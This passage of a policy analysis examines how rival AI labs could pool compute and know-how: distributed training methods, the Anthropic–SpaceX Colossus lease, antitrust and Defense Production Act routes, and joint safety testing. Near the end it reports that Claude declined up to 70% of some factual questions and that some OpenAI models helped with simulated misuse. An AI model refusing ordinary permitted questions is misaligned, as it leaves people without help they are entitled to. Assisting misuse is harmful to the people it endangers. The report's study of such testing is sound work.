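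Delay is a separate limit, because adding bandwidth doesn't shorten the time a signal takes to travel. A signal in optical fiber covers 4,800 km in about 24 milliseconds. That delay is trivial if the sites exchange data once every 20 seconds, but it would be crippling if one copy of the model were split across two sites. Even between neighboring buildings at Meta, the delay is 30 times as long as within a rack, so Meta's engineers keep each copy in one building and send only gradients between buildings.

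The third limit is failure, which Salpekar and colleagues expect every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. In a conventional run, each failure stops the whole cluster and restarting takes about 10 minutes, so the cluster does useful work only 44% of the time. Meta raised this to 80% by stopping only the copy of the model that was using the broken chip.

Adding another company's chips makes failures more frequent, and some failures are hard to trace. On an earlier Meta run with 32,000 chips, corrupted calculations caused 37 interruptions. Meta's engineers traced the interruptions to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In a shared run, the engineers might have needed permission to inspect a competitor's servers.

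### What labs have done with dedicated fiber

Labs have trained models across several data centers for years. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google did so for Gemini Ultra. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run on several groups of 8,960 chips each, spread across more than one data center. Hardware failed several times an hour, but the run continued at about 97% of its normal speed while the broken part recovered. The technical notes *multicluster training* report that OpenAI has confirmed using more than one cluster for GPT-4.5.

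Google's data centers for Gemini 2.5 were close together, but Microsoft is trying longer distances. It has used its own fiber to link its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* In a company blog post that TechRadar quotes, a Microsoft manager says the network runs "one complex job", with many sites supporting it. OpenAI is among the network's users, TechInformed reports. It isn't clear how large a model anyone has trained across both sites, or how much the distance slowed training.

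In theory, the method could work at a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt training run for a hypothetical model with 72 trillion weights, using 23 sites between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia connected by 4,800 km of fiber. Each exchange between sites would take about 0.22 seconds and each batch about 5 seconds, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The links would need 15 times the capacity of Microsoft's network, but they would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

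So the price of fiber is unlikely to stop a pooled project. Permits could take longer to get than the money, since the cables would cross many states, and each link adds a point of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power. OpenAI's lease of a 10-gigawatt campus fits that prediction (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). But power and cooling limits are already pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers, according to Shilov (2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*).

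### Training with fewer exchanges

Sites without dedicated fiber can train together by exchanging less data. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends only the change in its weights since the last exchange. A coordinator averages these changes, applies the result to the shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends back the new weights.

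If the sites exchange data once every 100 steps instead of at every step, traffic falls by a factor of 100. In DeepMind's original tests, sites could run up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

Researchers have since refined this method. Sites can round each number to 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. A version called Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces, at different times, while training continues. In the DeepSeek example, exchanging 4-bit numbers every 100 steps would mean sending 5.4 trillion bits every 33 minutes. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry that in nine minutes. If the sites kept training in the meantime, they would lose very little time, even though the same connection is too slow for the ordinary method.

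In the basic method, one slow or broken site still holds up the rest, a weakness that *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tries to fix. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the waiting. Its coordinator updates the model with whatever has arrived, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and lets a site that dropped out catch up later. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a run split into eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could continue on fewer chips when some failed.

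Training separately also lowers the model's quality, though researchers disagree about by how much. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one group to eight is like cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. On that estimate, eight equal sites would do the work of about five. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no meaningful loss with eight groups on models of up to 9 billion weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which the method did better as models grew, and sometimes beat ordinary training.

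If the loss does shrink with size, it should be smallest for frontier models. That is an extrapolation, though, because Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, announced in 2025, has 2 trillion weights, more than 200 times as many as the largest model in Google's comparison.

### The largest demonstrations

Most of the long-distance training runs with published results are small by frontier-lab standards. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run so far over ordinary internet connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a Google test between American regions. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes joining three public supercomputers, including Oak Ridge's Frontier.

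| Run | Weights | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of eight chips | Chips were calculating 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups, most of them probably eight chips | Chips were calculating 94.5% of the time |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | More than 20 times as fast as ordinary methods on the same links |
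| Frontier, LUMI and Snellius, 2026 | 0.6 billion | Three supercomputers, up to 7,400 km apart | Clearly worse than a model trained at one site |

Nvidia has also tested training with a larger model, of 340 billion weights, between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. In each round, its participants spent 20 minutes calculating and 70 seconds exchanging data, although the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. They kept the exchanges short by compressing their updates by a factor of more than 146. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on some other tests, and the two models' training data differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of training methods.

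Llama 2 dates from 2023, however. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, by the usual rule of six calculations per weight for each token of text. That is roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. A government program could connect much larger sites than these volunteers had, so the small scale is due more to who has tried this than to a technical limit. But a method proven on about 160 chips may not work as well on a million.

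Anyone could join the Covenant run, so its organizers tested updates on sample text and rejected any that looked copied or harmful. A run shared by rival labs would need similar checks, since one bad update can damage every copy of the model.

Rivals face a deeper problem because DiLoCo normally puts a full copy of the model at every site. A company that lends its data center to a competitor's training run therefore has a copy of the competitor's newest weights. The startup Pluralis splits the model so that no participant needs to hold all of it, but its largest published run had only 8 billion weights.

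### Different chips and different machines

The labs also use different kinds of chips. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia, Google on its own TPUs, and Anthropic on a mixture that includes TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each kind has its own software: CUDA for Nvidia, ROCm for AMD, Neuron for Amazon, and the XLA compiler for Google. Shared programming tools hide some of the differences, but frontier labs tune their code closely to the chips they have, and moving it to another kind can take months of specialist work.

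DiLoCo makes mixing chips easier, because each site can use its own software internally and exchange only changes to the weights. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of TPU at once. The slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers deliberately added more variation in speed. The model was still about as good as when every group waited for the others. Both generations run Google's software, though, so this was much easier than joining TPUs to Nvidia chips.

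The run on three supercomputers is a harder test. Snellius, in the Netherlands, has Nvidia chips, while Frontier and Finland's LUMI have AMD chips. At first the faster site in a pair finished its share of each round early and sat idle 75% of the time. Giving it more work cut its idle time to 8%.

The resulting model was disappointing. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained on Snellius alone (lower is better). A separate run on two of the three machines took almost 20 hours to process text that Snellius alone processed in under six. The model was tiny, which probably makes the method look worse than it would at a larger scale. But Palanciyan and colleagues call the value of such training "operational rather than competitive". It lets scientists combine allocations of computing time that are each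 too small to train anything.

Their account also explains why scientific supercomputers are awkward for an AI lab to work with. Scientists submit jobs to a queue, each job has a time limit, and no site can start one on demand when two others are ready. One machine's security rules allowed only short web requests to the outside, so the researchers had to rewrite their communication system. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes similar trouble with firewalls and incompatible software that no single operator controls.

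The hardware differs too. Frontier's designers built it for simulations that need 64-bit precision, and each of its nodes closely links four AMD accelerators. Each Nvidia rack at Microsoft's Fairwater sites links 72 chips, so a copy of a large model fits much more easily. The Energy Department's newer machines, such as Solstice, are closer to commercial AI clusters. For a large training run, Solstice would be far more useful alone than in a network that included Frontier.

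### Classified machines

A classified data center can't simply share a training run with a commercial data center. The government keeps secret networks apart from the internet, and anything that passes from a secret network to an open one must go through a review or a filtering device. Those controls work for documents and small files, but not for the trillions of bits of numerical data that the sites would exchange during training, which no reviewer can read.

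The model updates that sites exchange may themselves be secret. If a site trains on classified text, its updates carry traces of that text, and a model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data. Sending the updates to an open site could therefore leak secrets, even if nobody sent any documents.

Moving a finished model the other way, from commercial machines to a classified system, is much easier. After a lab trains the model, the government can copy it onto the classified system and adapt it there, as it has done with OpenAI's model on the Venado supercomputer. The adapted version then has to stay on that system, so the lab learns little from it.

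Spreading an unclassified training run over several sites has mixed effects on security. Intelligence specialists told the Harrises of Gladstone AI that links between distant campuses would be too vulnerable. Encryption can protect the data on those links, but someone could still cut the cable. Training that can continue without one of its sites would limit the damage from a cut cable or an attack on one building. But each additional site with a full copy of the weights gives a thief another place to steal them.

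### Which work divides well

Pretraining is the worst case. Most other AI work involves much less communication between sites:

| Work | What travels between sites | How well it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Running finished models | Questions and answers | Very well |
| Generating training data | Finished text | Very well |
| Small experiments | Instructions and results | Very well, if each one fits at one site |
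| Reinforcement learning | New weights one way, scored attempts the other | Well, except for the weight updates |
| One large pretraining run | Changes to every weight, again and again | Poorly without dedicated fiber or a method like DiLoCo |

Reinforcement learning is the most important of these for current models. The model attempts many problems, a program scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing, and distant machines can do it with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines helped train a model of 32 billion weights in a 2025 run called INTELLECT-2, and the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as the ones updating the model.

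The new weights still have to reach those machines, but the transfer can be quick. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test on a model of 9 billion weights, with training in one data center and attempts in another. When every chip fetched the new weights over the long-distance link, each waited 7.8 seconds. When only one pair of chips fetched them and the rest copied from that pair, the pair waited 2.5 seconds. A frontier model would take longer, but the exchange is rare enough that a lab can wait minutes for it.

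Work that divides easily may take up most of a lab's compute. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, training runs use only 20% of the leading lab's compute, and part of that is presumably reinforcement learning. Some experiments in the other 80% are too large for a small site, because labs test their methods at close to full size before a major run. Older chips with little memory also run the biggest models poorly. Even so, distance alone would rule out only a minority of a pooled project's uses for extra chips.

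Partial pooling could therefore support a good deal of AI research. Partners could take over inference, synthetic data generation and many experiments, and produce attempts for reinforcement learning, while a lab kept its best campus free for pretraining. Anthropic's lease on Colossus 1 already makes this possible between rivals. The national laboratories' machines could also contribute, though they are small compared with a lab's own supply and scientists are waiting to use them.

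But most of these jobs require the model to be on the partner's machines. Labs routinely send finished chatbots to rented data centers, but sending an unreleased model, which might be months ahead of anything competitors have, is a much bigger risk. A lack of trust will probably limit this kind of pooling well before bandwidth does.

A merged company would start with the same buildings, chips and cables as the separate labs. OpenAI's code wouldn't immediately run on Google's TPUs, and the sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta would be just as far apart. The company would have less reason to hide weights from its own sites, and a single management could assign each job to the chips that suited it and order matching hardware in future. It could also lay fiber between its largest campuses, which might take a year or more. Until then, most of its benefit would come from divisible work that the separate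 labs could already share by agreement, and its largest pretraining runs would still depend mainly on its largest campuses.

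## What rival labs can share without merging

Rival labs have shared hardware despite distrusting each other. In 2026, one frontier lab rented a whole data center to another, and both kept their models and methods private.

### The Colossus rental

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built in Memphis to train its Grok models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the site at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within a month. Epoch AI counts that as about 300,000 H100-equivalents, probably more than all the Energy Department's supercomputers combined.

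SpaceX had to disclose the price because it was about to sell shares to the public. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The deal also covered part of Colossus 2, bringing the total to about 325,000 chips. The price is roughly $5.30 per chip-hour. Epoch AI thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium, though some of the chips are newer than the H100 and worth more.

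The companies enlarged the deal over the following months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the terms that each company filed with regulators:

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December |
| Total | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | During 2029 |
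| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days, for either side | 90 days, for either side |

At the full rate, Anthropic will pay about $37 billion a year, two and a half times the original $15 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic already supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, more than the US government did.

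The deal is easy to leave for one so large. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that SpaceX had asked for the short commitment. SpaceX's lawyers told regulators in June that the company could "easily" rent the capacity to someone else if Anthropic left. Musk also posted that SpaceX could reclaim the machines if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Euronews (2026) noted that this condition was not in the press release and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. The software developer Simon Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm. The condition hardly matters from early 2027, because SpaceX can then give 90 days' notice without accusing Anthropic of anything.

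Anthropic has ordered a great deal of computing capacity elsewhere, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the company's lease of SpaceX capacity could end before the replacements are ready. A government program that relied on a lease like this would run the same risk.

### Why xAI agreed

Musk's explanation was that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a less flattering account that people familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg. They said SpaceX had tried to link Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than 10 miles away, but delays on an aging network hindered the effort. Microsoft has linked sites 700 miles apart, so the network was probably a bigger problem than the distance.

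According to 卜's *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, Colossus 1 also mixes several generations of Nvidia chips, which slows training, whereas SpaceX's newer sites have more uniform hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* explains that Anthropic mostly avoids these problems because it uses the site for inference. The site could therefore be good for running Claude even if it is poor for training Grok.

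Money was the other reason for the rentals. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks three factors probably played a part: making SpaceX look better before its share sale, a shortage of compute, and a talent for building data centers. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, although that includes Grok and the coding company Cursor as well as rent.

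Other AI developers also rent from SpaceX. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google pays about $920 million a month and Reflection pays $150 million. By November, Musk was warning engineers that wasting chips was a firing offense, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). He also said that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI.

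### Whether the market already does the job

The rental, which the companies arranged without a merger or a government order, supports the view that chips already go to whoever values them most. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. For a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year, that equals about two months of growth (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 4 = 0.16 years).

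But the chips went to whoever would pay most, and a national project might have used them for something else. Anthropic used the new capacity to raise its customers' usage limits. That may have freed other machines for research, but the deal didn't require this.

xAI also gave up a site it was struggling to use and kept the better ones for itself. A lab that believed it was close to automating AI research might refuse to rent out its best chips at any price, and that is when the merger in *AI 2027* takes place. Anthropic's own share prospectus contains a similar worry. It warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of its compute, might "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

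As far as the public terms show, SpaceX provides Anthropic only with computing time. SpaceX gets no rights to Claude, Anthropic gets no access to Grok's code, and neither lends the other researchers. Anthropic also keeps its expertise in using mixed hardware. It assigns work to four kinds of chip through software that took "years of significant investment to build", and SpaceX doesn't need to see how that software works to rent out its machines.

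### Why know-how is harder to share

The owner of leased chips gets them back when the lease ends, but a lab that explains a training method to a competitor can't take that knowledge back. It would therefore have to charge for every future use of the method, including uses that neither lab can foresee.

Model weights are the most complete form of this knowledge. A competitor with a copy could run the model on its own chips and sell the same service without paying for the research or training. It could also use the model to generate training data for its own next model. Labs therefore sell answers from their models but keep the weights private, and their terms of service generally forbid customers from using those answers to build a competing model.

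Methods are easier to move than weights because people can remember them, and researchers told the Harrises of Gladstone AI that explaining them may take only minutes. Labs can't do much to keep experts from leaving, since most labs are based in California, which doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Meta offered researchers enormous pay packages in 2025. Departing staff may use their general skills but may not take trade secrets, and the two are hard to tell apart. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied.

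Some know-how spreads between rival labs without a merger, but slowly and in fragments. A researcher who changes jobs may remember which experiments worked, but can't legally bring the code, the data or the full record of failures. A merged lab would have all of these on its first day, along with the people who could explain them.

The government can't freely pass what it learns from one lab to another. The Pentagon's contracts provide for briefings from each company, but the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. If an official learns from OpenAI that an expensive method failed, and then hears that Google is about to try it, the official can't warn Google unless OpenAI agrees. To share information among the labs, the government would have to get each one's consent by contract, limit what the others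 could do with the information, and offer something valuable in return.

Microsoft and OpenAI have shown that companies can write such a contract. Under terms they published in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also had rights to OpenAI's research, defined as the confidential methods used to develop its models, until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. These terms went much further than any known government agreement, and Microsoft was building its own models at the time.

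Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI and owned about 27% of it, so it gained when OpenAI did well, unlike an ordinary competitor. The partnership has since cooled. Shared ownership may be the most realistic way to compensate separate labs for sharing know-how. The government stakes that officials have reportedly discussed wouldn't by themselves give the labs stakes in one another.

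### The antitrust problem

Labs that wanted to cooperate would also need to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Fixing prices or dividing up customers is illegal whatever the justification. A company that violates the act can face criminal fines and private lawsuits for three times the damage, and its executives can go to prison.

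Joint research is usually safer. Courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Under a 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a research venture that notifies the government normally pays only actual damages if it later loses an antitrust case. Five labs could probably work together on detecting deception in AI models without much legal risk. A joint program to build the next frontier model would be riskier, because its members would include most of the companies able to build one.

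An agreement to slow down is even riskier. If the leading labs agreed to delay a dangerous model, a customer or a smaller competitor could call it an agreement to restrict output. The labs would answer that the delay was for safety, but courts have been reluctant to accept the argument that competition itself is dangerous. A merged lab wouldn't have this problem once regulators had let the merger through, because the law doesn't treat a decision inside one company as a conspiracy between competitors.

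Fourteen American semiconductor companies formed SEMATECH in 1987 to do joint research and catch up with Japan. The Defense Department paid about half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year. The members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were unwilling to share their best ones. So SEMATECH turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers, which could benefit every member without requiring them to reveal much. AI labs might similarly cooperate on securing data centers or testing chips long before they shared a training method.

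### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets competitors cooperate with some protection from antitrust law, under Section 708. Unlike a priority order, a voluntary agreement needs the companies' consent. The government sets one up like this:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. An official also needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting companies.
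2. The government announces a meeting in the Federal Register and generally opens it to anyone with an interest. It keeps a full transcript.
3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would do the job.
4. The companies carry out the agreement, usually through more detailed plans of action, while both antitrust agencies monitor them. It lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

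A company that is later sued can then defend itself by proving that it acted within the agreement and followed the rules. The defense doesn't cover side deals. Section 708 stays in force when most of the Act lapses, so labs would keep this protection even if Congress didn't renew the Act in time.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. Manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies wanted to discuss shortages and decide where to send scarce goods, which competitors normally shouldn't do. The agency held a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August, five months after the president declared an emergency. The first plan of action, which covered protective equipment such as masks and gloves, followed in December.

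That was slow for an emergency, although later users had an example to follow. The Justice Department could act faster by sending companies a letter saying it didn't intend to challenge their plans. In July 2020 it sent such a letter to six drugmakers, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, that wanted to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. They could start planning how to use one another's factories before anyone knew whose drug would work, and they agreed not to discuss prices.

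AI labs could use either method to plan who would supply chips after a major cyberattack, or to agree on tests that every lab must run before training a more capable model. The government doesn't seem to have set up a voluntary agreement for frontier AI, though President Trump used this part of the Act for munitions in June 2026. Even under such an agreement, a lab could keep its best methods to itself. Section 708 removes a legal reason to refuse to share them, but the commercial reason is probably stronger.

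### What the labs tell each other and the government

The labs share most readily when secrecy would hurt all of them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models, attacks on them and dangerous new capabilities. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly began using the forum to share information about Chinese developers who were copying their models' abilities, a form of cooperation meant to keep know-how from spreading.

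Government programs mostly collect information from each lab separately. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing of frontier models and early access to those with advanced cyber abilities. Transformer quotes policy analyst Dave Kasten, who called the order's 30-day review period a "reasonable compromise" but wanted to know how much officials would learn about models that companies were already using internally. Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. Another analyst, Dean Ball, thought the order was laying the groundwork for a licensing system and objected that the details were classified.

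If the order works, it will give officials better access to the newest models, which is one of the things a merger is supposed to provide. But the order as described provides no compute for a common project and no way for labs to share research with each other. Anthropic has reportedly placed staff at the National Security Agency to help the agency use Mythos. They may teach the agency a lot, but this arrangement doesn't pool compute or share research with OpenAI or Google either.

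The White House followed the order with less formal arrangements. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". On September 29, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

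Those steps require no sharing of compute or research. Common standards could still help the labs cooperate later, because a company might be more willing to put an unreleased model in a competitor's data center if an auditor had checked the building. An auditor who works for several labs might also notice that one has solved a safety problem the others still have, but would presumably have to keep each client's secrets, as officials do.

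### The closest thing to joint research

The closest well-documented case of joint research between leading rivals is an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. Each lab ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results that August. Each relaxed some of the external filters on its own models so that the other could test how the models themselves behaved.

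Each lab found things the other could use. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including drug synthesis and planning attacks. Anthropic thought o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

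The exchange worked partly because neither lab had to reveal much. The testers queried the models through the ordinary customer API, so they never had access to the weights. They could see that a model behaved badly without learning how its maker had trained it. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its commercial terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for safety testing.

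In the scenario *AI 2027*, the rival companies' researchers join OpenBrain and work on one model with half the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for a few weeks, then went back to competing. A modest next step would be to test each other's models before release, while there is still time to change them. Planning experiments together would go further, because each lab would have to tell the other what it had already tried.
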